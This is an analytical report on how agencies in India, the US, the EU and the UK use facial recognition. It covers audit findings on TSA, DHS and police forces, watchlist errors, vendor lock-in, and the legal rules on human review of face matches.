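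Face scans could save little staff time at India's food centres, because they do not replace a clerk. The worker, who often knows the women in her village, now also has to operate the software. Rizwan surveyed 163 anganwadi workers, and three quarters reported frequent network failures. Each attempt took over three minutes, and the checks added more than three hours to the working day. Unions circulated the survey, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer. At a jobs-scheme site in Maharashtra, scanning 100 labourers takes more than an hour, according to Sakal's *मनरेगा मजुरांची हजेरी आता ‘फेस रीडिंग’वर*.

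The ministry argues that the app has cut the workload by replacing 11 paper registers. That may become true, but a book by Ramani Atkuri, excerpted in Scroll, reports that only 66 of 780 districts had given up all their paper registers. In the others, workers may be keeping two sets of records. Some workers also pay to keep the system running. One in Jharkhand spends nearly 1,000 rupees a month, almost a tenth of her pay, taking women to an office 12 kilometres away where the signal is strong enough.

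A fallback check works only if the agency keeps the people and places that provide it. In Rajasthan, a postman used to bring the pension in cash, and the pensioner's thumbprint on paper served as the yearly proof of life. The state replaced that visit with a digital check, so when the app fails, the family or a volunteer has to do what the postman did.

The food programme has a similar weakness. A woman who registers with a voter card instead of Aadhaar needs a supervisor's approval, but one in three posts for supervisors and project officers was vacant in March 2022. In West Bengal, a single supervisor may be responsible for 92 centres, when the recommended number is 25. The state also had the most people without a face match in June 2026, and all 177,178 of them depend on these supervisors. West Bengal is one of India's largest states, so the total does not prove that the vacancies are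 to blame.

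## Who checks the agencies, and where do the checks fail?

Congress's audit office, the inspectors general of federal departments and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board all examine how US agencies use facial recognition. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office does most of this work. These bodies have found serious faults, including a contractor that could copy passengers' identity documents without TSA's knowledge and a border watchlist with thousands of wrong records. Agencies corrected some faults within a year or two, but others remained almost five years later, partly because the American auditors can recommend changes but cannot order them.

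### Systems that managers did not know about

In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used facial recognition in criminal investigations, and all 14 used systems owned by someone outside the federal government, such as a state police force or a private company. Only one of the 14 knew which of these systems its employees were using.

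An agency in that position cannot check how accurate a system is or whether the people searching it have had any training. GAO told the other 13 to track which outside systems their staff used and then assess the risks. Twelve accepted both recommendations, and the Postal Service accepted one fully and the other in part. The table shows the progress six of the agencies had made by March 2026.

| Agency | Tracks outside systems | Has assessed the risks |
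|---|---|---|
| Secret Service | Since early 2022 | September 2024 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | Since January 2022 | Stopped using them by August 2023 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Since June 2022 | November 2024 |
| FBI | Since August 2022 | June 2025 |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | Not yet | Not yet |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives | Not yet | Not yet |

The firearms and drug agencies both say they are waiting for their parent department, the Justice Department. In December 2023, the department issued an interim policy that requires its agencies to track their use of facial recognition, but then put the final version on hold. The firearms bureau has not drafted its own policy, and the drug agency stopped work on one. GAO counts the tracking recommendation as partly met because of the interim policy. Since that policy already requires tracking, waiting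 for the final version is a weak reason for not tracking yet.

GAO closed most of the other recommendations after seeing a new rule, form or assessment. Some of these measures are easier to audit than others. Secret Service staff must record the name and owner of each outside system and the date they used it, which an inspector can check. CBP staff must notify the agency's privacy office about new technology, so that safeguard depends on staff reporting it and on the office being free to object. The recommendations cover only outside systems, so CBP could meet both that it received without assessing Mobile Fortify, which it built itself.

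British police have had a similar problem with other software. In September 2026, the ICO found that Metropolitan Police staff had opened about 500 accounts on an unapproved platform for sharing information about shoplifters. The force had suspended use of the platform two years earlier and resumed it in January 2026 with new safeguards, but the ICO still ordered the force to tighten its control of outside technology.

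### The directive that left the website

In September 2023, DHS issued Directive 026-11, which set rules on facial recognition for all its agencies. It required tests for unintended bias and gave US citizens the right to opt out of most uses outside law enforcement. It also barred agencies from taking enforcement action based on a face match alone. The department's privacy, civil rights and technology offices had to review every use, old or new.

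The directive was still on the department's website on 14 February 2025 but disappeared soon afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. When PCLOB asked, DHS would not say whether the rules still applied or whether it planned to replace them. The web page about the directive is now labelled "archived content".

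Removing the directive from a website does not repeal it, but the uncertainty over whether it is still in force has practical effects. TSA passengers' right to decline a face scan rests on departmental policy, not statute. ICE officials' reported view that a match is "definitive" is hard to reconcile with the directive's ban on acting on a match alone. If the directive is in force, ICE seems to be ignoring it. If it is not, immigration officers are no longer bound by the department's most specific rule against relying on the app.

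The directive also required DHS to check its own systems. In January 2025, the department published a report required by the directive, with test results and other performance data for eight priority uses, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. The directive also required the chief privacy officer to review periodically whether agencies were following privacy policy. No such review had taken place by May 2025, so this check was failing even before the directive's status came into doubt.

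DHS still has a general directive on artificial intelligence, which it revised in September 2026. The revision keeps a ban on relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, civil penalties or denials of benefits. But it lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, and the officer must consult relevant officials and record the reasons.

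Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objects that waivers have no expiry date and require neither independent review by the privacy and civil rights offices nor disclosure to Congress or the public. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he says in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. How much the waiver weakens the ban will depend on how often the officer grants one, which the public may have no way to find out.

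### A watchdog with one member

Congress created PCLOB after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to protect privacy and civil liberties in counter-terrorism work. In January 2025, a White House official emailed two of its members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They did not, and President Trump fired them. That May, a federal judge ruled the firings unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate both men, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025).

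The D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) then suspended that order while it considered whether Congress had limited the president's power to remove board members. The case was still pending in November 2026. A lawyer for the two men argued that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it moved PCLOB out of the Executive Office of the President (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). James (2026) writes in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the ruling could also affect other agencies.

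When PCLOB's review of TSA was ready in May 2025, the board had too few members to vote, so it published the findings as a staff report with the approval of Beth Williams, its one remaining member. The findings are public, but no board has adopted the recommendations, which makes them easier for TSA to set aside. The staff were also finishing a project that a full board had opened in June 2019, so the report is not evidence that PCLOB could begin reviewing newer systems such as Mobile Fortify.

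The damage may extend beyond airports. In an interview with Just Security, LeBlanc raised European concerns about an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States. Europeans had relied heavily on PCLOB's independent reports under that agreement.

Even a fully staffed regulator can miss a problem if nobody tells it. In 2024, British police chiefs ordered a higher threshold for their custody-photo searches because they knew the searches were biased. The ICO learned of the bias only in late 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The regulator called this disappointing but acknowledged that the Home Office and the police were taking steps to reduce the bias.

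### What a contractor could copy

PCLOB's staff described TSA's one-to-one scanners as "a nearly ideal case of data protection" because the machines normally delete passengers' data quickly. In September 2026, the DHS inspector general confirmed that this deletion generally worked, but also found that a contractor repairing or upgrading the machines could extract images of passengers' passports and driving licences without TSA knowing.

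TSA had no clear rules on the contractor's access to passenger ID data, according to Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID*. The agency kept no record of what the contractor extracted, could not confirm that the contractor had deleted it properly, and did not tell passengers that their data might have been stored.

TSA has an authorised procedure for keeping passenger data to test the machines. Signs warn travellers, selected scanners hold the data for 24 hours, and TSA moves it to an encrypted drive. DHS researchers may then keep some of it, including the photos, for up to two years. The contractor's access during maintenance bypassed these safeguards.

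In the public summary, the inspector general calls the lapse a "significant weakness" but does not name the contractor, say how many passengers were affected, or allege that anyone misused the images. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, presents the lapse as a weakness in the technology's ability to protect passengers' data. But the machines deleted data as designed in normal use, which suggests that the weakness was in TSA's supervision of its contractor.

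TSA accepted all three recommendations on the problem. By September, it had agreed with the inspector general on how to carry out two of them, but not the third, and all three remained open. The problem could grow if TSA goes ahead with its plan to have private companies help run the gates, because contractors would then handle passengers' data every day as well as during repairs.

A second audit that autumn found wider weaknesses in how TSA controlled computer accounts, though it did not link them to the face-matching machines. TSA had given some accounts high-level permissions without authorisation, and it did not always close the accounts of people who had left, according to ExecutiveGov's *TSA Tightens IT Access Controls After DHS OIG Audit* (2026). Staff had been tracking thousands of accounts across 79 systems on spreadsheets. The auditors also blamed staff shortages, as FedScoop reported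 in *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds*. TSA accepted all five recommendations, began reviewing the powerful accounts monthly and, in July 2026, introduced a process for closing leavers' accounts.

### Results the public cannot see

The inspector general's covert checkpoint tests with fraudulent identification come close to what PCLOB had asked TSA to do. They led to three findings and six recommendations, of which TSA accepted five and rejected one. By September 2026, TSA and the inspector general had agreed on a plan for four of them. The test results and the recommendations are classified or otherwise unavailable to the public.

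TSA has a good reason to hide details that would help an impostor learn which forgeries work. Publishing an overall detection rate would reveal much less and let the public compare the machines with the officers they replace. Alternatively, an independent body could read the results and report whether they are reassuring. PCLOB's staff had access to restricted security documents for their TSA review, but without a quorum the board is poorly placed to do this.

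Congress has had trouble getting complete information from TSA about its use of biometrics. It ordered TSA and CBP to report on the technology, and they did so in 2019. Two years later, the inspector general found that TSA's documents left out required material, including an estimate of how often it rejected fraudulent credentials. In November 2024, 12 senators from both parties complained that TSA had still not given Congress evidence that facial recognition was necessary to catch fraudulent documents or shorten queues.

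TSA also avoided a separate reporting duty. Congress has barred DHS from spending money on a pilot until the department explains how it will assess the results. In 2023, TSA decided that its face-matching trials did not meet the legal definition of a pilot, partly because it had always meant to use the machines more widely. It therefore filed no report, and Congress did not get the plan for judging whether the machines worked. TSA may be right about the definition, but it kept calling the trials pilots on its website and in a privacy assessment, so the public could easily have thought that it had not yet decided to keep the machines.

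DHS publishes an inventory of its AI systems, which should show how it manages the risks of the most consequential ones. It posted an update in July 2026, more than three months after the government's deadline. In it, CBP had reclassified a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity as lower risk and deleted the risk information it had supplied. CBP gave no reason, and DHS did not respond to questions from FedScoop, which reported the change in *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. DHS said it had also downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, because officials do not base decisions mainly on its results.

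DHS has also restricted the release of internal forms in which its agencies describe the privacy risks of new technology. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts exempt from disclosure*, DHS told staff to label the forms as drafts to prevent their release under freedom of information law. It also reportedly removed several CBP officials who questioned whether this was legal. Much of what the public knows about the local police version of ICE's app comes from an internal privacy form. The removals also weaken CBP's answer to GAO, because that answer relies on staff reporting new technology to the privacy office.

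### Wrong records on a border watchlist

Human review is meant to catch cases where the software matches the wrong face, but it cannot help someone whose face is matched correctly to a record that is wrong. A British case shows how errors in records can persist, although the ICO's account of it does not mention facial recognition.

On 2 October 2024, the Home Office introduced Helios, a system that lets border officers search watchlists held by several agencies. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. With Helios, only the agency that owned a record could change it, and the Home Office gave officers no proper way to report a mistake. It also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it "virtually impossible" to identify the record that needed correcting, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information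 failings at UK border*.

In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to act on them. Others may have reported nothing because they did not know how. Border officers wrongly detained some people for extra checks because of inaccurate records.

On 25 October 2025, almost 13 months after Helios started, the Home Office introduced a temporary online form for reporting errors. Officers can now identify a case by its reference number, and staff investigate each report and correct or delete the record, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*. By March 2026, officers had submitted more than 6,500 reports and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. The ratio of roughly three removals to every four reports suggests that officers were good at spotting errors once they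 could report them.

The ICO issued a reprimand, a formal criticism that carries no fine. It welcomed the temporary form but told the Home Office that the form's permanent replacement must correct mistakes without delay. The Home Office also wants to use live facial recognition to find people who have broken immigration rules. If its watchlists contain similar errors, the cameras could identify someone correctly but send officers to them because of a mistaken record.

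### Tied to one supplier

An agency that finds a fault in its software has little leverage over the supplier if switching to another would take most of a year. The State Department's face searches run on software from IDEMIA, which also supplies TSA's scanners. A new supplier would have to convert every stored photo into its own templates. In 2018, the department said it had about 360 million photos and that converting them could take nine months under the best conditions, according to Biometric Update's *State Department biometric testing plans raise privacy questions as vendor lock-in persists*.

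IDEMIA now says the system holds more than 430 million faces. At the 2018 speed, a switch would take almost 11 months, though newer computers should be faster. The department could run both systems during the switch, but it would have to pay for both.

The department depends on IDEMIA for more than templates. Two of the company's other products are built into the department's online application system, and a plan to replace that system is on hold. In 2018, the department owned the data for training its human examiners but not the training software. Changing suppliers could therefore disrupt the human review that is supposed to catch the facial recognition software's mistakes.

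The department has a separate contractor to test the system, but IDEMIA owns the technology, so the contractor needs software licences from the company it is checking. The contractor cannot do its work without IDEMIA's cooperation, though that does not mean IDEMIA can alter the results.

The original contract was due to end in September 2023. The department has extended it to March 2027, and its potential value now exceeds $81 million. In November 2026, the department began looking for possible suppliers for a successor contract that could run until 2032. It also wants a test system with at least two million images from its own files to compare IDEMIA's software with rival products and measure accuracy for different groups. The results would help it choose a supplier, but switching would still have a cost.

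The department's 2024 privacy assessment says that its biometric system uses no test data, and it is unclear whether another assessment covers the test system's new images. Biometric Update's *Identity checks reach further* reports that the procurement records also list an unexplained "X Gallery" that would gain about 23 million entries a year.

### Complaint forms with no place for face scans

Passengers could report some problems that auditors miss. TSA's complaint form has categories such as broken locks, lost property, screening and civil rights, but PCLOB's staff found no option for facial recognition. A separate DHS form, for travellers who have trouble boarding or crossing the border, had none either, so someone the scanner repeatedly fails to recognise has to choose a category that does not fit.

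TSA identified at least 97 complaints that mentioned facial recognition between May 2023 and February 2024. Some were about missing signs or officers who gave wrong information about the right to decline. TSA receives about 2,000 complaints of all kinds a day, so these made up roughly one in 6,000. The share may be low because few passengers have problems, because complaints filed under other headings are hard to find, or because passengers do not know they can object. In a 2019 trial where signs and staff told people they could opt out, 0.18 per cent of about 13,000 travellers did so.

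Even when a complaint arrived, neither TSA nor DHS had a procedure for investigating it. PCLOB's staff point out that a simple check could sometimes solve the problem, for example by showing that a traveller needs a better licence photo. Several complaints from one checkpoint could reveal bad lighting, and a pattern of complaints from one ethnic group could reveal bias in the software. The staff recommended a dedicated procedure in May 2025, but TSA does not have to adopt this or any of their other recommendations.

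A better form would still not help people who do not know why an officer stopped them. None of the travellers wrongly held because of errors in Helios has complained to the Home Office. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border*, the ICO thinks this may be because the department never told them a wrong record was the cause.

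## What does the law require of human review?

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the rules often require a person to be involved when an agency relies on facial recognition, but they rarely specify how carefully that person must compare the faces. In many cases, a trained officer who glanced at a screen and had the power to reject the match would probably comply. When a passport gate accepts a traveller, the rules may not require anyone to compare the faces.

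| | United States (federal) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | A budget office memorandum, with no general statute | The AI Act and data protection law | Data protection, equality and human rights law, and police policies |
| Uses covered | Those in which the result is a principal basis for an important decision | Live police use now, other remote identification from December 2027, and one-to-one checks under data protection law | Most public uses, but under general laws |
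| Must a person check a match? | Agencies must provide "suitable" oversight but can waive it | Two people must, from December 2027, with exceptions for police and borders | The Metropolitan Police requires it, and other important decisions usually need human involvement |
| What must that person be able to do? | Interpret the result and act on it | Understand the system's limits and overrule it | Play a meaningful part in the decision |
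| Remedy | An appeal "when appropriate", or a lawsuit under other laws | A complaint to a regulator, or a court claim | A complaint to the regulator, or a court claim |

### United States: a memorandum in place of a statute

Congress has not passed a general law on how federal agencies may use facial recognition. The Congressional Research Service lists options for Congress, including requiring standard accuracy tests, overseeing agencies without new legislation, and leaving regulation to the states. Some narrower federal rules exist, including one, in force since 26 December 2025, that extended CBP's face scans to all noncitizens entering or leaving the country. US citizens may decline the scans.

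The closest thing to a general rule on human review comes from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the office's director, Vought (2025), ordered agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to public services.

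Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including biometric identification by law enforcement, one-to-many searches in public places, and biometric checks that control access to online benefit services. Mobile Fortify, TSA's Touchless ID and face matching through Login.gov seem to qualify. TSA's one-to-one scanners are not on the list, so they count as high-impact only if they meet the general definition.

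For a high-impact system, an agency must:

- test it before use, in a way that reflects real conditions
- assess its likely effects, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop it review the assessment
- monitor it for errors and harm
- train and assess operators, so that they can interpret the results and act on them
- provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases"
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
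- let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate

Each agency decides what oversight is "suitable", and a quick glance by someone who had completed the training could satisfy these rules. The rules do not require an officer to check every match before anyone acts on it, or to judge the faces before seeing the software's result.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the safeguards, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. But an official can record that a use on the list is not high-impact because the software's output is not a principal basis for the decision. DHS gave a similar reason for downgrading the visa database described in the previous section. ICE would struggle to make that argument about Mobile Fortify if its officials treat a match as "definitive", as Bennie Thompson reported.

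An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows. These conditions partly address Tom Bowman's objection that DHS's own waivers have no expiry date and need not be made public, but they apply only to high-impact AI.

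The memorandum exempts pilots from its safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People should be able to opt in or out where possible. The exemption gives agencies a reason to call a trial a pilot, whereas TSA avoided its duty to report to Congress by deciding that its trials were not pilots.

The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a person whom an agency misidentifies cannot sue the agency for violating it. They have to sue under the Constitution or a statute, as the plaintiffs did in Oregon and Illinois. Detroit's stricter rules came from the settlement of one such lawsuit and bind only that city's police.

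Members of Congress have proposed several laws. One House bill, H.R. 3782, would stop the federal government from using facial recognition to verify identity, which would presumably end TSA's face checks. The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would write passengers' right to decline a TSA face scan into statute. Another House bill, the Facial Recognition Act of 2025, would require law enforcement agencies to have NIST test their systems every year for accuracy and bias. The tests would not assess the officers who review the systems' results.

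Some state laws go further. The Congressional Research Service reports that in the past five years at least 18 states have considered regulating police use of facial recognition. Oregon and New Hampshire ban its use with police body cameras. Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for certain uses, such as continuous surveillance and real-time identification. They also require government agencies that use the technology to publish an accountability report, train staff and test their systems.

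Washington's statute also requires "meaningful human review" when a state or local agency uses facial recognition to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. It defines this as review by someone who has been trained and has the authority to change the decision. The definition doesn't say how thorough the review must be, so a trained officer with that authority could comply by only glancing at the result. Police may not treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of evidence they need for an arrest. The law does not cover TSA or ICE, because they are federal agencies.

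### European Union: two people, with exceptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is strictest about live facial recognition by police. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned its use in public places except for three purposes:

- searching for missing people, or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
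- finding suspects in serious crimes, from a list in the Act, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, police may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, in advance except in emergencies. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the cameras. Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on a match alone. The Metropolitan Police's watchlist of about 17,000 people, some listed because of court restrictions, would be hard to fit within these limits.

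The ban covers law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences. Using cameras to search for people who had only overstayed a visa would therefore seem to fall outside the ban. It would probably still count as high-risk, the Act's category for uses that are legal but subject to special duties.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes remote biometric identification, in which a system picks people out from a database without their active involvement. Under Article 14, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. None of the American rules described above requires a second reviewer.

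However, EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match is most likely to lead to a stop or detention in these areas. If a country used the exception fully, the rule would mainly protect people identified by other public bodies and private companies.

The rule may not require much of the two reviewers either. According to a recital, a part of the EU AI Act that explains its purpose but is not binding on its own, the system's operator can be one of the two, the rule should not cause unnecessary delay, and an automatic log of the two verifications could be enough. The reviewers might therefore comply by each taking a quick look and clicking.

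Two reviewers still catch more false matches than one. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained reviewers accepted 21 per cent of the hardest false matches. If two such reviewers made their mistakes independently, both would accept only about 4 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because the same lookalikes tend to fool everyone. It would be higher again if the second reviewer could see the first one's answer, so the word "separately" in the Act is important.

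Article 14 also sets general standards for human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. The agency using the system must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. These duties make good review possible, but they do not require an agency to measure how many false matches its reviewers catch.

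These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the amendment accompanied by *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deferred them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. The amendment did not postpone the ban on most live police use of facial recognition.

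### Passport gates and other one-to-one checks

The AI Act's high-risk biometric category excludes one-to-one verification systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Its high-risk category for borders also excludes the verification of travel documents. An ordinary passport gate therefore doesn't need two reviewers or the other oversight that Article 14 requires.

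The gates must still comply with data protection law, which the EU AI Act does not change. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions to this right are narrower for biometric data. The agency needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must protect the person's rights. If it relies on consent, the person must be able to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

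Police and prosecutors follow a separate EU directive with a similar rule. They can make such a decision without human involvement only if a law authorises it and gives the person at least the right to human intervention.

A cursory human check is riskier for an agency under the GDPR than under the AI Act. Under European regulators' guidance on the GDPR, a token check does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a face match that officials almost always accept.

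Article 22 protects people from decisions that affect them, so at a gate it does more about wrongful rejections than about false matches. If a gate rejects an honest traveller and an officer then checks the passport, the officer makes the decision that counts. If the gate opens for an impostor, the impostor has no reason to ask for human review, and Article 22 gives other passengers no right to request it. The right to human intervention is more valuable in remote benefit checks, where a false non-match can cost someone their income, but it still depends on the agency having enough staff to handle requests.

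### United Kingdom: what the courts have decided

Britain has no statute specifically for police facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, within the limits of human rights, data protection and equality law.

The leading case is *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), in which Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in 2017 and 2018. The Court of Appeal declared that this use was not "in accordance with the law", as the right to private life requires, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also carried out an inadequate data protection assessment and breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how a policy may affect different groups.

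A lower court had rejected the equality claim, partly because an officer checked every match. Two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree on a match before anyone approached a member of the public. The Court of Appeal ruled that this "human failsafe" did not satisfy the equality duty. The judges noted that people also make mistakes, especially when they identify someone they have never seen before. And checking each match could not replace finding out whether the software was biased, which the force had not tried to do.

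An officer, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed 290 alerts and reported no sign of bias by sex or ethnicity. Of those alerts, 208 were false. The false alerts made up 66 per cent of the alerts for men and 82 per cent of those for women. Many of the false alerts for women matched the same two faces on the watchlist. The judges found the review insufficient because Edgell did not know the make-up of the whole crowd, whose data the system had deleted. The supplier had refused to disclose details of its training data, but commercial secrecy did not excuse the force from its duty.

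Under equality law, a police force must also take reasonable steps to find out how the software treats different groups, however carefully its staff compare the faces. Essex Police eventually did this with its two tests.

The second major case began near London Bridge in February 2024, when the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker who tries to keep young people out of violence, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, record that officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. A photo of his passport on his phone helped to resolve the matter. The force later paid him a settlement over its earlier policy.

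Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged the force's new policy of September 2024. The policy requires officers to assess each alert and consider what might have caused it. They must not stop a person automatically, although the "general expectation" is that they will approach the person. Officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for an arrest, search or detention. They should make further enquiries first, unless the person does not cooperate and the officers honestly believe they must act at once.

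This policy distinguishes between talking to someone and using force or legal powers. A glance at the two images might be enough for an officer to start a conversation, but it should not be enough for an arrest. As described earlier, officers seem to have corrected most of the Met's false alerts only after speaking to the person.

In April 2026, the High Court dismissed the challenge. The judges held that the policy set clear enough limits on who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go that these decisions did not depend on an individual officer's whim. The policy allows cameras at places where crime is high or missing people are likely to be, at protected sites and events, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. A small area can qualify as a crime hotspot if it is in the top quarter of its district for crime or for the rate at which crime is rising,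 so at least a quarter of these areas could qualify.

The Met won the case, but the ruling is narrow. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the claimants' framing of the case left significant questions unanswered. The claimants did not argue that the cameras were disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. According to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*, the judges accepted that a discrimination claim with proper evidence might succeed. Thompson said he would appeal.

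The court also refused to consider much of Carlo's evidence about what officers did in the street, because the case concerned the policy as written. She had described an officer who tried to stop a passer-by for covering their face. A force can therefore win such a case with a good written rule on human review, even if nobody has shown that its officers follow it.

### Britain's 2025 change to automated decisions

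Until recently, British law closely followed Article 22 of the GDPR and generally restricted automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows organisations to make most significant decisions by machine if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request.

This change relaxes the rules much less for face checks than for, say, automated credit decisions, because the Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. An agency still needs the person's explicit consent or a suitable basis in law to make such decisions. The police follow separate rules with a similar restriction.

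The limits on automated decisions do not apply if there is "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not specify how long a reviewer must look or how many errors they must catch, though ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. Clicking "accept" on every match would probably not count, but glancing at two photos and sometimes rejecting the match might, even if the officer missed most of the software's mistakes.

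Someone harmed by an unlawful decision can complain to the ICO or go to court for compensation. These remedies work only if the person learns that a machine was involved, and the Helios errors showed that people do not always find out why an officer stopped them.

### The plan for a new watchdog

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a new framework on 4 November 2026. An independent watchdog would oversee police use and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Forces would have to use systems that have passed rigorous independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A legal code of practice would set detailed standards. Policing Minister Sarah Jones had said in October that the Police Reform Bill would introduce the framework, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for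 police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

The testing rule would make much of what the Bridges judgment required an explicit duty, and it would stop a force from relying on its supplier's assurances. But the announcement does not include a rule on human review. It quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who counts "a real police officer making the final decision" among the safeguards. The plan includes no test of how well that officer spots a false match, so for now a quick glance would be enough to meet it.

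Police use would also have to be "intelligence led", meaning that officers believe wanted people could be in the area. With 17,000 people on a watchlist, that is probably true of almost any busy street in London. The rule will limit use of the cameras only if the law requires evidence about particular people or places.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees some police use of these technologies. He welcomed the plan but wants to know which safeguards will be in the statute and which only in the code, what powers the watchdog will have to audit and inspect, and whether it will have enough money and expertise, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached". The threat of an injunction partly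 answers this objection, though the government intends injunctions only for extreme cases.

The watchdog would also have to work alongside existing regulators. In its February 2026 submission, *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, the ICO supported responsible police use but insisted that data protection law remain central. Otherwise, a police force might follow the new code and assume it had met all its duties.

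It is unclear how far the framework will cover immigration enforcement. The November announcement mentions only the police and, in a separate code, private companies. The government's longer consultation response promises a framework for "law enforcement organisations, including policing, and other public bodies", but only for law enforcement and limited safeguarding purposes, as Biometric Update reports. That would cover a search for someone wanted for an immigration crime, but might not cover a search for someone who had overstayed a visa, which is usually a civil matter.

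Existing oversight may not fill the gap. The Home Office says Webster's office and the ICO both oversee immigration officers' use of live facial recognition. But Webster told Liberty Investigates that this use is outside his remit and that the Home Office had not consulted him about the policy. The ICO can still enforce data protection law, but the watchdog may have no power to stop civil immigration searches unless the new bill covers them.

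## What arrangements would make human review effective?

Reviewers have the best chance of catching a false match if they judge the faces before they see the software's answer and check other evidence before anyone acts. Most of the evidence for these arrangements comes from experiments with volunteers and from past failures, because few agencies have published tests of their own reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of how public bodies check AI systems, cites research by Green, who argues that rules requiring human oversight often assume reviewers have abilities that nobody has tested.

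### Judging the faces independently

People who see the label "same person" are more likely to accept two different people's faces as a match, so an agency can reduce the software's influence by hiding its answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. This is easy to arrange at a staffed desk, but an officer then has to examine every face, and the agency gives up most of the time savings it hoped for.

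Hiding the software's result from reviewers is harder when they see only matches. A police operator who receives an alert knows the software found a match, even if the screen shows no score. A force could mix in decoys, which are pairs of similar-looking strangers, and discard them once the operator had answered. In the 16 Essex deployments described earlier, one decoy for each real alert would have raised the average number of comparisons per deployment from nine to 18. The decoys would also show how often each operator accepts a false match.

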